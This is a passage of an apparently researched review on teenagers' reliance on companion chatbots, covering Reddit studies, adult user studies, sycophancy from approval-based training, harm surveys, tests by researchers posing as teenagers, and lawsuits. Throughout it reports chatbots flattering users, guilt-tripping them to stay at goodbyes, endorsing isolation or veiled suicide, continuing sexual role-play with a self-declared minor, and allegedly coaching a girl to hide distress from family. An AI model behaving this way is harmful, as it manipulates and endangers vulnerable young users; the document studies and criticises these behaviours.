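Experimental evidence gives this argument some support, but the effect is small. In the UK trial, warm versions of the chatbot made adults only 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information than cold versions did, and even users of the cold versions were fairly comfortable. Sharing something personal with a chatbot also does a teenager little good if it leads to nothing further.

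The main argument against warmth is that teenagers may miss out on social practice. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, told ASU News in *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) that small moments of social connection in the teenage years prepare people for later relationships. Neugnot-Cerioli adds that teenagers learn when a joke falls flat or a friend disagrees, because they have to revise what they believed about the other person. A chatbot that always reassures them gives them little reason to do so. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes companion chatbots as both making it easier for teenagers to open up and fostering dependence.

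A more specific problem with the relational script is that the chatbot promises to have the student's back "no matter what happens", but it can't sit with them at lunch or speak up for them in the group.

Kim thinks chatbots for children should be transparent by default, with exceptions for uses such as tutoring or therapy, where some rapport may help. This seems sensible because warmth increased adults' attachment without improving their health. But a transparent chatbot doesn't have to be as impersonal as the one in the experiment. It could say kindly that being ignored is horrible, mention that it is only software, and ask which friend or adult the student could talk to, a combination that neither script used.

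## Teenagers' own accounts of relying on companion chatbots

Teenagers who write on Reddit about relying on companion chatbots describe comfort, creative play and practice for real relationships, but also lost sleep, neglected friends and repeated failures to quit. Their accounts show that these experiences happen and how they unfold, but not how common they are. The accounts are also weak evidence that chatbots caused the unhappiness many of the posts describe. Studies of adult companion users include more measurements but also leave the cause mostly uncertain.

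### 318 posts from a Character.AI forum

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied r/CharacterAI, a Reddit forum with over 2.5 million members. They searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "obsess", "unhealthy", "quit" and forms of "addict". Removing duplicates and deleted posts left 5,535.

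The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to identify posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. They told it to accept a post only if it was very certain of the author's age, which could be stated or implied. On 100 test posts, the model's classifications matched a researcher's fairly well (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The model kept 497 posts, and the researchers removed irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 318 posts from 291 accounts.

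Nobody checked the posters' ages, so a few may be adults. After discussing the themes with the team, one researcher sorted all the posts into them, so it's unclear whether another reader would have sorted them the same way.

The search terms are a bigger problem than either of these. A teenager who role-plays for half an hour on Sundays and thinks no more about it has little reason to write a post containing the word "addicted", so the sample consists almost entirely of teenagers who were already worried about their use or strongly attached to a chatbot.

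### The six components of addiction

The researchers sorted the posts using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's framework, which divides behavioural addiction into six components. They counted the posts for each theme within a component, but not for the component itself. Since one post can contain several themes, the total for a component lies between the count for its largest theme and the sum of the counts for all its themes. The last column gives this range.

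| Component | Meaning | What one teenager described | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use clashes with other activities or with a wish to stop | Skipping classes to use Character.AI | 60–171 |
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts and life | Regarding a character as a girlfriend for months and thinking about her all day | 43–144 |
| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | Deleting the app but still feeling guilty about "abandoning" the characters | 22–33 |
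| Tolerance | A person needs more and more | Finding that a week's screen time had reached 89 hours | 13–18 |
| Relapse | A person quits and then returns | Reinstalling the app whenever they felt low | 15 |
| Mood modification | A person uses the activity to change how they feel | Getting bots to offer comfort and say they believed in the user | 13 |

Some of these labels fit the posts loosely. Of the posts counted under withdrawal, 22 were about being upset by changes to the platform, such as deleted characters or stricter filters, much as fans get upset when a television series is cancelled. Only five posts described thinking about Character.AI after quitting. Under tolerance, 13 posts described use that began casually and became more serious, but most hobbies also develop this way.

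The low count for mood modification understates how often it appeared in the posts. The researchers counted another 39 posts about using Character.AI to cope with stress or escape from problems, but they listed these as reasons for starting to use the app.

The evidence is strongest for conflict. In 60 posts, teenagers said they were frustrated that they couldn't stop, and in 40 they described putting Character.AI ahead of schoolwork, friends or looking after themselves. The most common theme appeared in only 19% of the sample, even though the posts were selected for language about dependence. The true share could be higher, because someone asking for advice on quitting may not mention that they also sleep badly. Namvarpour and colleagues don't report how many posts contained several components, so it isn't clear whether many teenagers had all the components or most had only one.

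### Why teenagers start, continue and stop

Most of the posts don't explain why the teenager started using a companion chatbot. Among those that do, the most common reason was coping with distress (39 posts), followed by loneliness (24), mental health support (13), creative work (10) and boredom (8). One teenager made a bot to act as a father. Another enjoyed creating stories with their own characters without having to write everything themselves.

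Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that teenagers who came to over-rely on chatbots were more likely to have started for emotional reasons than for fun. This is plausible, but the researchers counted no reason for starting in at least 224 of the 318 posts, and lonely teenagers may be more inclined than bored ones to explain how they started.

Teenagers often kept using the app because they were attached to a particular character. Some also found that talking to people had become less appealing by comparison, and one said it was hard to leave when the possibilities seemed endless.

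Interviews give a fuller picture of how reliance can build up. For *The adaptive ecological trap*, two researchers interviewed 38 students aged 12 to 18 at two schools in central China for about 55 minutes each. The students used generative AI for homework as well as company, so their accounts are not only about companion chatbots.

The researchers describe dependency as a loop in which a student turns to AI to meet an unmet need, then gets less practice at solving problems or dealing with people, which makes the original need greater. One boy was bad at physics but feared his teacher would think he was stupid if he asked for help. A girl in eighth grade stayed up late chatting with AI and was too tired to concentrate in class. When her exam results fell, her parents took away her phone and they had fierce arguments, after which she wanted to confide in AI even more.

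This result is partly due to how the researchers chose the students. Teachers nominated students who showed signs of dependency, such as preferring chatbots to socialising after school. The students then had to answer yes to at least four of six questions, including whether AI had ever lowered their grades or reduced their time with friends and family. A student who had used AI heavily for a year without any trouble would probably not have qualified. The researchers also acknowledge that the loop is a sequence based on students' perceptions rather than measurements.

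In 18 of the Reddit posts, teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had new friends, a relationship or other priorities. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. These accounts support the idea that unmet needs drive much of the use, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that teenagers who rely on chatbots can't stop.

Other teenagers decided to stop after realising how the app was harming them (40 posts), or asked the forum how to quit (36). Another 17 left because they thought the filters had become too strict, with one complaining that even hugs were blocked. Filters can make a chatbot less appealing, but they don't give a lonely teenager anyone else to talk to. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, so teenagers can no longer use the app in the same way as when these posts were written.

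### Comfort, identity and practice for relationships

A larger Reddit study from September 2026, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, has more on what teenagers gain. Its three researchers, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, began with 895,600 posts from 260 communities. They used keywords and GPT-4o mini to find posts probably written by teenagers, then extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar quotations, and the researchers interpreted the groups.

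In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model attributed to teenagers seemed to be by teenagers, but the model missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. It relied partly on clues such as mentions of parents, teachers and exams, so it may have been more likely to miss teenagers who wrote only about their chatbot characters.

About 40% of the posts described chatbots as an always-available source of support, and 44% mentioned harms such as guilt, trouble with schoolwork or loss of control, with some posts doing both. The figures can't be used to weigh benefits against harms, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress and told the model to prioritize quotations about dependence.

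In individual accounts, one user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than doing so with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit them. Another found it easier to describe panic in a role-play scene than to explain it directly. A third practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then had the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

The same kind of role-play could also discourage someone from pursuing a real relationship. One user felt guilty about pursuing a person at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. This suggests that reminding teenagers that they are talking to software may not be enough to prevent attachment.

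Some effects on identity were unwelcome. One user was uncomfortable with how much they were starting to resemble the characters they played. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Users also reported chatbots ignoring the role or limits they had set, including one that continued a sexual role-play after the user said they were underage.

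The two Reddit studies agree, but they share two researchers, a method of judging age and probably some posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. The Chinese interviews are more independent, and those students also described a chatbot as a safe place for secrets and then as a reason to see less of other people.

### What an account can and can't establish

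Many separate accounts describe deleting an app, missing a character and reinstalling it. Some of these posts may be exaggerated or invented, but the best explanation for so many similar accounts is that this happens to some teenagers.

Teenagers' accounts can also reveal the order of events. One teenager used Character.AI only occasionally at first and began using it every day as they became depressed. A cross-sectional survey would have recorded only that the teenager was depressed and used the app heavily. Researchers can use details from such accounts to design better questionnaires, for example by asking how often a teenager has deleted and reinstalled an app as well as how many hours they spend on it.

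But the number of posts is almost useless for estimating how common a problem is. If 100,000 teenagers have trouble quitting and one in 300 writes a post about it, the forum gets about 330 posts. If only 1,000 have trouble but three in ten write a post, it gets 300, which is nearly the same number.

How well a teenager's account shows cause depends on what they are trying to explain. A girl who chats until 3 a.m. is a good judge of why she is tired the next day, but a much worse judge of why she has been unhappy for a year. One teenager who used to get straight As wrote that they had lost their motivation and flair. Character.AI may have been responsible, but so may depression or a harder year at school, and nobody can observe how that year would have gone without the app. The unhappiness may also have come before the chatbot use, as the two-wave study of Chinese adolescents suggests.

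### Enthusiasm or illness?

Some researchers object to describing heavy use of technology as addiction. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that existing scales draw on models of substance abuse, and that intense use isn't harmful unless it causes distress or interferes with a person's life.

A 15-year-old who loves football can arguably show all six components of addiction, though most people would say she has a hobby. She thinks about football all day, plays to cheer herself up, trains more every year and is miserable when she is injured. After a bad defeat she swears she will give up, but she is back a week later, and she argues with her parents about homework.

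In one of the Reddit posts, a teenager makes a similar point, asking whether spending a lot of time on Character.AI is really bad if it brings joy. Calling this teenager an addict could do harm. Shame appeared in 18 of the posts, and some teenagers were hiding their use, so a frightening label might make them less likely to tell anyone.

In other posts, teenagers reported skipping meals, sleeping badly and no longer answering friends. Many wanted to stop using the chatbots but couldn't. A teenager who loves football, by contrast, wants to keep playing, and her hobby probably brings her friends and tires her out by bedtime.

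The objection is a convincing criticism of the word "addiction", but it doesn't show that these teenagers are fine. Lost sleep, lost friendships and loss of control are better signs of a problem than the number of components of addiction a teenager's story seems to fit. Namvarpour and colleagues prefer the term "overreliance" and accept that the addiction framework may have oversimplified the teenagers' emotions.

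The choice of word also affects how adults respond. Taking the app away seems sensible if the problem is that it is addictive. But if a teenager uses it to make up for something missing in their life, that thing will still be missing once the app is gone, as it was for the girl whose parents confiscated her phone. A teenager who has lost control of their use may need help with both problems.

### Replika users before and after

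Studies of adults can test some of these ideas with larger samples and comparison groups. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit posts by 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after each user first posted on a Replika forum. It compared these users with similar Reddit users who discussed general-purpose chatbots, discussed voice assistants or did not post about AI assistants. The users' ages are unknown, but Replika officially restricts use to adults.

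Software estimated how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships.

This design doesn't remove the effect of a breakup or a death shortly before someone starts using Replika. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that interviewees often began using companions at such times. Joining a Replika forum also gives people a reason to write about loneliness, a common subject there.

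The software's errors could matter too, since it was right only about 90% of the time in tests. If it were equally accurate on ordinary posts, and 10 in every 1,000 really expressed suicidal thoughts, it would correctly flag 9 of them but wrongly flag 99 of the other 990. A small rise in flagged posts could then come from a change in what people write about rather than in how they feel. Aalto University says the findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful, which seems right.

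### Which Character.AI users are worse off

The Stanford-led study *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States. About 42% were aged 18 to 25, so of the adult samples, this one is the closest in age to the teenagers on Reddit.

11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. A teenager who says they use Character.AI for fun may therefore also be using it for company. In their later study, Zhang and colleagues had Character.AI users rate companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity separately.

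People who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the paper reports that this link was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively. The gap widened because heavy users with other main purposes were better off than light ones, not because heavy companionship users were worse off. Each additional standard deviation of intensity went with well-being that was 0.30 higher among users with other main purposes, but with almost no difference among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01).

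Among people who used chatbots for companionship, well-being was 0.30 lower (0.08 − 0.38) for each additional standard deviation of self-disclosure. Confiding in a chatbot could be bad for people, but unhappy people also have more to confide. Of the most personal conversations in chat histories that users had donated, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

Both patterns depend on the roughly 133 people who named companionship as their main purpose. Neither was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots. The survey was also cross-sectional, so the low well-being may have come first.

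### Two weeks with and without a companion

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether people feel worse when they stop using companion chatbots. Its participants were 102 adults in Australia who had already used role-play companions. They talked to characters on a platform built to resemble Character.AI for seven days, then went seven days without using it.

Each day, participants rated their mood with emojis when they logged in, after five minutes of chatting and after ten. Mood tended to rise during the sessions. The researchers had sorted participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety, and the rise was statistically significant in three of the groups. This fits the many posts in which teenagers say that chatbots comfort them, but the study had no comparison activity, so ten minutes with a friend or a good book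 might have helped at least as much.

Depression scores also fell over the first week in the two groups that had started with the most depressive symptoms. Regression to the mean could explain this, since the researchers had put people in those groups partly because their scores were high.

The study provides no good evidence for its most worrying claim, that depression rebounded in one of these groups after the chatting stopped, which would resemble withdrawal. The group had only 10 people, and the reported p-value of 0.040 conflicts with the test statistic printed beside it. That statistic (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which is not statistically significant. Participants had also spent only about ten minutes a day on the required chats and surveys, so their week off is a poor guide to what happens when a teenager who has been chatting for 89 hours a week tries to quit.

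## Engagement-driven design and severe harm: surveys, chatbot tests and lawsuits

The way companies train and design chatbots may be part of the reason some teenagers can't stop using them. In experiments with adults, flattering replies made people more certain they were right, and clingy replies to a goodbye kept them chatting a little longer. Many teenagers report harmful experiences with chatbots, and families have sued over several deaths, but nobody has measured how often chatbots contribute to severe harm.

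### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Most chatbots go through a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to score replies by how much people will probably like them. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Nagata and colleagues point out that this training makes chatbots prone to sycophancy, because it can favour replies that validate the user.

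Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In the usual mathematical model, the gap between two replies' scores depends on the share of people, *p*, who prefer the first one:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a girl describes a quarrel with her sister, and 55% of people prefer the reply that takes her side. The gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of that reply by

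$$e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$$

where β controls how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that used to take the girl's side half the time would now do so 88% of the time, although 45% of people preferred the other reply. Real training is messier than this, and companies also train their chatbots to avoid flattery.

Engagement-driven design means product choices meant to increase how long or how often people use a product. Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it, but it becomes engagement-driven design if a company keeps it because flattery brings users back.

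### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Other users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

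The paper's headline figure, that AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, seems to be a difference of 49 percentage points. On general advice questions, for example, people approved in 39% of cases, and a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and a typical model gave such a reply to less than a third of the general questions.

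In the most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 US adults, with an average age of 36, to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. They randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also 0.5 points less willing to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. But they rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions (by 13%).

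The experiment compared an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one, so part of the gap may come from the disagreeing chatbot making people doubt themselves. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The researchers measured what people intended to do but didn't check whether anyone apologised.

Effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 adults read a chatbot's reply to an imagined conflict. In one of them, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, which made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This matters for the debate about relational style, because a company could make its chatbot sound less like a friend without making it flatter users any less.

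None of these participants were teenagers. The best hint about younger people comes from an experiment described by Nagata and colleagues, in which adolescents took more risks when a virtual character encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. A machine's approval can therefore influence adolescents for better or worse, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are easier to influence than adults. The consequences may be greater for adolescents, though, because a single missing apology could spoil the school year for a 14-year-old with only two close friends.

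### Memory, notifications and goodbyes

Memory and notifications also affect how long people use a chatbot. A chatbot that remembers details of a teenager's life, such as an exam or a pet, is easier to talk to the next day, and switching to another app means explaining everything again. Notifications bring people back when they weren't thinking about the chatbot. Nagata and colleagues suggest that families turn off personalised replies and notifications designed to increase use.

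That is reasonable as a precaution, but the evidence on these two features is thin, and products meant to help people, such as Kai, use them too. Reminders also can't do much if users don't want to talk to the chatbot. In the Catalan pilot, many students soon stopped answering the invitations.

Researchers have more directly tested another technique, discouraging users from leaving after they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations contained one more often.

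The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. After four exchanges they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition, which covered making the user feel guilty, hinting that the user would miss something, and talking as if the user needed permission to go. The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

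There are several reasons for caution:

- The paper's summary refers to "1,200 real farewells", but the language model GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations, and the researchers picked the goodbyes from a list.
- De Freitas has a stake in the company behind Flourish, and two of the authors decided which replies counted as manipulative.
- The definition includes mild replies such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say.
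- On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, users create many of the characters. A clingy reply may come from how a user wrote the character, or from a model imitating romantic fiction, rather than from a company's decision to keep people online.

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults, with an average age of 42, chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. Participants then had to send a goodbye and got one of six randomly assigned replies. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes:

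| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 | 1.59 |
| Wanting to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The paper's claim that they increased engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, which amounts to 82 seconds.

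People mostly stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. In 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. In a later experiment, manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so companies may lose users this way in the long run.

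Guilt played no measurable role, but these adults had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A teenager who has talked to the same character for months may react differently. One on Reddit felt guilty about "abandoning" characters after deleting the app. Staying an extra minute and a half is trivial if it happens once, but several extra minutes at 1 a.m. every school night might matter. Nobody has tested these replies on teenagers or measured lost sleep.

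### A survey of 3,466 adolescents

The most widely quoted figures on harm to teenagers come from a 2026 study by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful experience with conversational chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 47.1% had at least one such experience. According to Nagata and colleagues, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

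It isn't obvious whom these percentages describe. The university's announcement refers to 47.1% of users in one place and of "the teens surveyed" in another, while Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, gives it as a share of users. Since 60.2% of the teenagers had ever used such a chatbot, the difference is large:

| Experience | Reported share | Share of all teenagers, if the base is users | Share of users, if the base is all teenagers |
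|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 13 harms | 47.1% | 28% | 78% |
| Encouraged to self-harm | 14.7% | 9% | 24% |
| Encouraged to have suicidal thoughts | 13.0% | 8% | 22% |

The percentages are probably based on users, because it is hard to believe that 78% of everyone who had tried a chatbot even once or twice had a harmful experience. If so, about 300 of the 3,466 teenagers said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

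The 13 experiences also differ greatly in severity. The most common was a request for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable (32.3%), and 17% said a chatbot had spread false information about them. Even "encouraged self-harm" could mean that a chatbot urged a teenager to hurt themselves, responded badly when they mentioned self-harm, or taunted them as a villain in a horror role-play.

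Joke answers could be a problem too. A few teenagers tick the most shocking option in surveys for fun, which inflates estimates of rare experiences. If 3% of this sample had done so, that would be 104 teenagers, equal to a third of the number who reported encouragement to self-harm. The answers give some reason to suspect this. Thirteen-year-olds, boys and heterosexual teenagers reported more harm. The last result surprised the researchers, because LGBTQ+ teenagers usually face more risk online. Also, 30% of all the teenagers (about half of users) reported using chatbots for emotional or mental health support, compared with 12% in the Pew survey.

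There are also innocent explanations. Younger teenagers may choose riskier apps or be worse at recognising when a character is playing a part. But even if only a tenth of the reports of encouraged self-harm were accurate, nearly 1% of teenagers would have received such encouragement, which is a lot of people for something that should never happen. The survey can't show whether any teenagers acted on what the chatbot wrote.

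### Researchers posing as teenagers

Tests avoid the problem of unreliable answers because researchers can read exactly what the chatbot wrote. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as troubled teenagers to ten companion and therapy bots and suggested six bad ideas to each:

| The teenager's idea | Bots that endorsed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
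| Staying in her room for a month | 9 |
| Dropping out of high school | 4 |
| Joining her AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| Dating an older teacher | 3 |
| Taking a knife to school | 1 |
| Trying cocaine | 0 |

Nagata and colleagues cite the first row when they write that 90% of the bots supported a depressed girl's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. That is accurate, but it was the worst result of the six. Overall, the bots endorsed about a third of the ideas. (The paper gives 19 out of 60, although the figures for the six ideas add up to 20.)

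The bots did worst on the idea of spending a month alone, which can sound like self-care, and best on ideas that sound dangerous. A bot that tends to agree might easily treat the month as a well-earned rest, but a month alone could cut a depressed teenager off from the friends, teachers and routines most likely to help. The three bots that endorsed "eternity" may not have recognised the phrase as a reference to suicide, which would be a failure of understanding more than of flattery.

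General-purpose chatbots have failed similar tests. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) describes an experiment by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. The researchers classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous. ChatGPT typically began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

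Companion chatbots may be worse. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues simulated adolescent health crises on the most visited companion and general-purpose chatbots (*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, 2025). Nagata and colleagues cite this study as evidence that companion chatbots often miss references to suicide.

Newer models seem to respond better when a teenager is direct. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of such tests, reports significant improvement over earlier versions in responses to explicit statements, and most chatbots now offer crisis resources. They still have more trouble with indirect hints. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they often missed warning signs spread over a longer conversation, which is how many teenagers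 would reveal them. Companies have since replaced their 2025 models, so the failure rates above are out of date. Repeating the same conversations on current models would be inexpensive and useful.

A test proves that a failure can happen, but it can't show how often teenagers encounter it. Researchers choose prompts that are likely to expose a problem and may keep trying after a refusal. They also give an obscure bot as much weight as a popular one. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day, or after a month of conversations with the same user.

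Passing a test is weak evidence of safety for a similar reason. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, cite OpenAI's estimate that each week over 1.2 million ChatGPT users of all ages have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to one in 1,000 of these users, about 1,200 people a week would receive one, but researchers who tested 60 such conversations would have a 94% chance of seeing none.

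### Lawsuits against Character.AI, OpenAI and Google

The lawsuits involve more severe harm than any of the experiments. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) reports that parents told a US Senate hearing about two teenagers who died by suicide after long interactions with chatbots. According to the parents, the chatbots had encouraged their plans. (In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988.)

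The first major case concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had become attached to a character on Character.AI before his death. His mother sued the company and Google in 2024, alleging that the product had drawn him into a harmful relationship and failed to get him help. The companies argued that free-speech law protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

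In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It replied in court that his suicidal thoughts began before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use.

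Many more suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight states filed on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had filed a similar one in June. The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, and that it promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

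The states treat ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Flattering replies can't prove this, because ordinary training can produce flattery without any such plan, but internal documents could if they showed that staff knew about the problem and kept it because it increased use. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such documents, which no academic researcher can do. The eight October suits shouldn't count as eight independent investigations, because the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages.

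The number of private suits against OpenAI is also growing. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced new suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that a California proceeding now combines many of the organisation's earlier cases.

The suit against Google, filed on 4 November 2026, concerns a 13-year-old girl and does not involve a death. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) gives her lawyers' account. In December 2025 she began using AI Mode heavily on a school-issued laptop. AI Mode is a feature of Google's search engine that runs on its Gemini model. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her lawyers allege that it diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, coached her to hide her distress from her family, and did not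 alert her parents or school.

These are one side's allegations, but they show why it can be hard to tell one kind of chatbot from another. The girl had not been looking for a companion, and her lawyers say the chatbot appeared in a search. They are suing partly under a new California law on companion chatbots, so the court may have to decide whether a search feature counts as one. By contrast, Alongside, the American school app, alerts staff to severe problems.

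In their November 2026 commentary, Hopkins and colleagues write that nobody has established a direct causal link between chatbots and the reported deaths. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about addiction to their social media platforms. That verdict may encourage lawyers to bring similar claims about chatbots, but it is not evidence of how chatbots affect teenagers.

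### What companies have changed

Character.AI made the biggest change when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Egypt Independent reports that OpenAI promised parental controls and age restrictions, and that Meta planned to let parents block teenagers from chatting with AI characters on Instagram. OpenAI introduced its controls in September 2025, and they let parents switch off ChatGPT's memory and set hours when their child can't use it.

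US state legislatures considered around 100 bills on chatbots this year, and 16 became law, according to Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

There is little independent evidence that these measures help teenagers. Age limits depend on knowing who is a child, and Nagata and colleagues note that users can get around age checks. Parental controls do little for teenagers whose parents don't know they use a chatbot, and most of the young people in the second RAND survey who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody.

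Restrictions on one app may also push teenagers to another. In the US phone records, from before Character.AI's restriction, PolyBuzz already had more young users than Character.AI. In the tests by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz was also more than twice as likely as Character.AI to respond manipulatively to a goodbye. If teenagers who lost access to Character.AI moved to PolyBuzz, the restriction could have made things worse for some of them.

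Suddenly losing a chatbot character can hurt too. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. A teenager who relied on a character every night might cope better if access were reduced gradually and they had help finding someone else to talk to.

Researchers could use the same kind of phone records to test the effects of the Character.AI restriction. They would compare teenagers who had used the app heavily with similar teenagers who had used other companion apps, before and after November 2025. The most useful outcomes to measure would be total time on all companion apps, late-night use and time spent messaging real people. A drop in Character.AI use alone would show only that the restriction was hard to get around.

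### What chat logs add, and why cases can't give a rate

A chat log is far more precise than an ordinary case history, in which a doctor or journalist reconstructs a teenager's last months from what relatives and friends remember. The log shows when the teenager first mentioned suicide, how the chatbot replied, and whether the conversations became longer or darker. If a girl writes that she is going to tell her father how she feels, and the chatbot advises against it, the log records the moment when the chatbot may have blocked a way to get help. Such an exchange is much stronger evidence of harm than heavy use alone.

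A log still can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The girl might have told her father anyway, or decided on her own not to. A few quoted messages can also mislead. In the Raine case, the parents and OpenAI rely on the same conversations. The parents cite replies that validated their son's thoughts, while the company cites replies that told him to seek help. Both kinds of reply can be real, so a court needs the whole log to judge how they fitted together.

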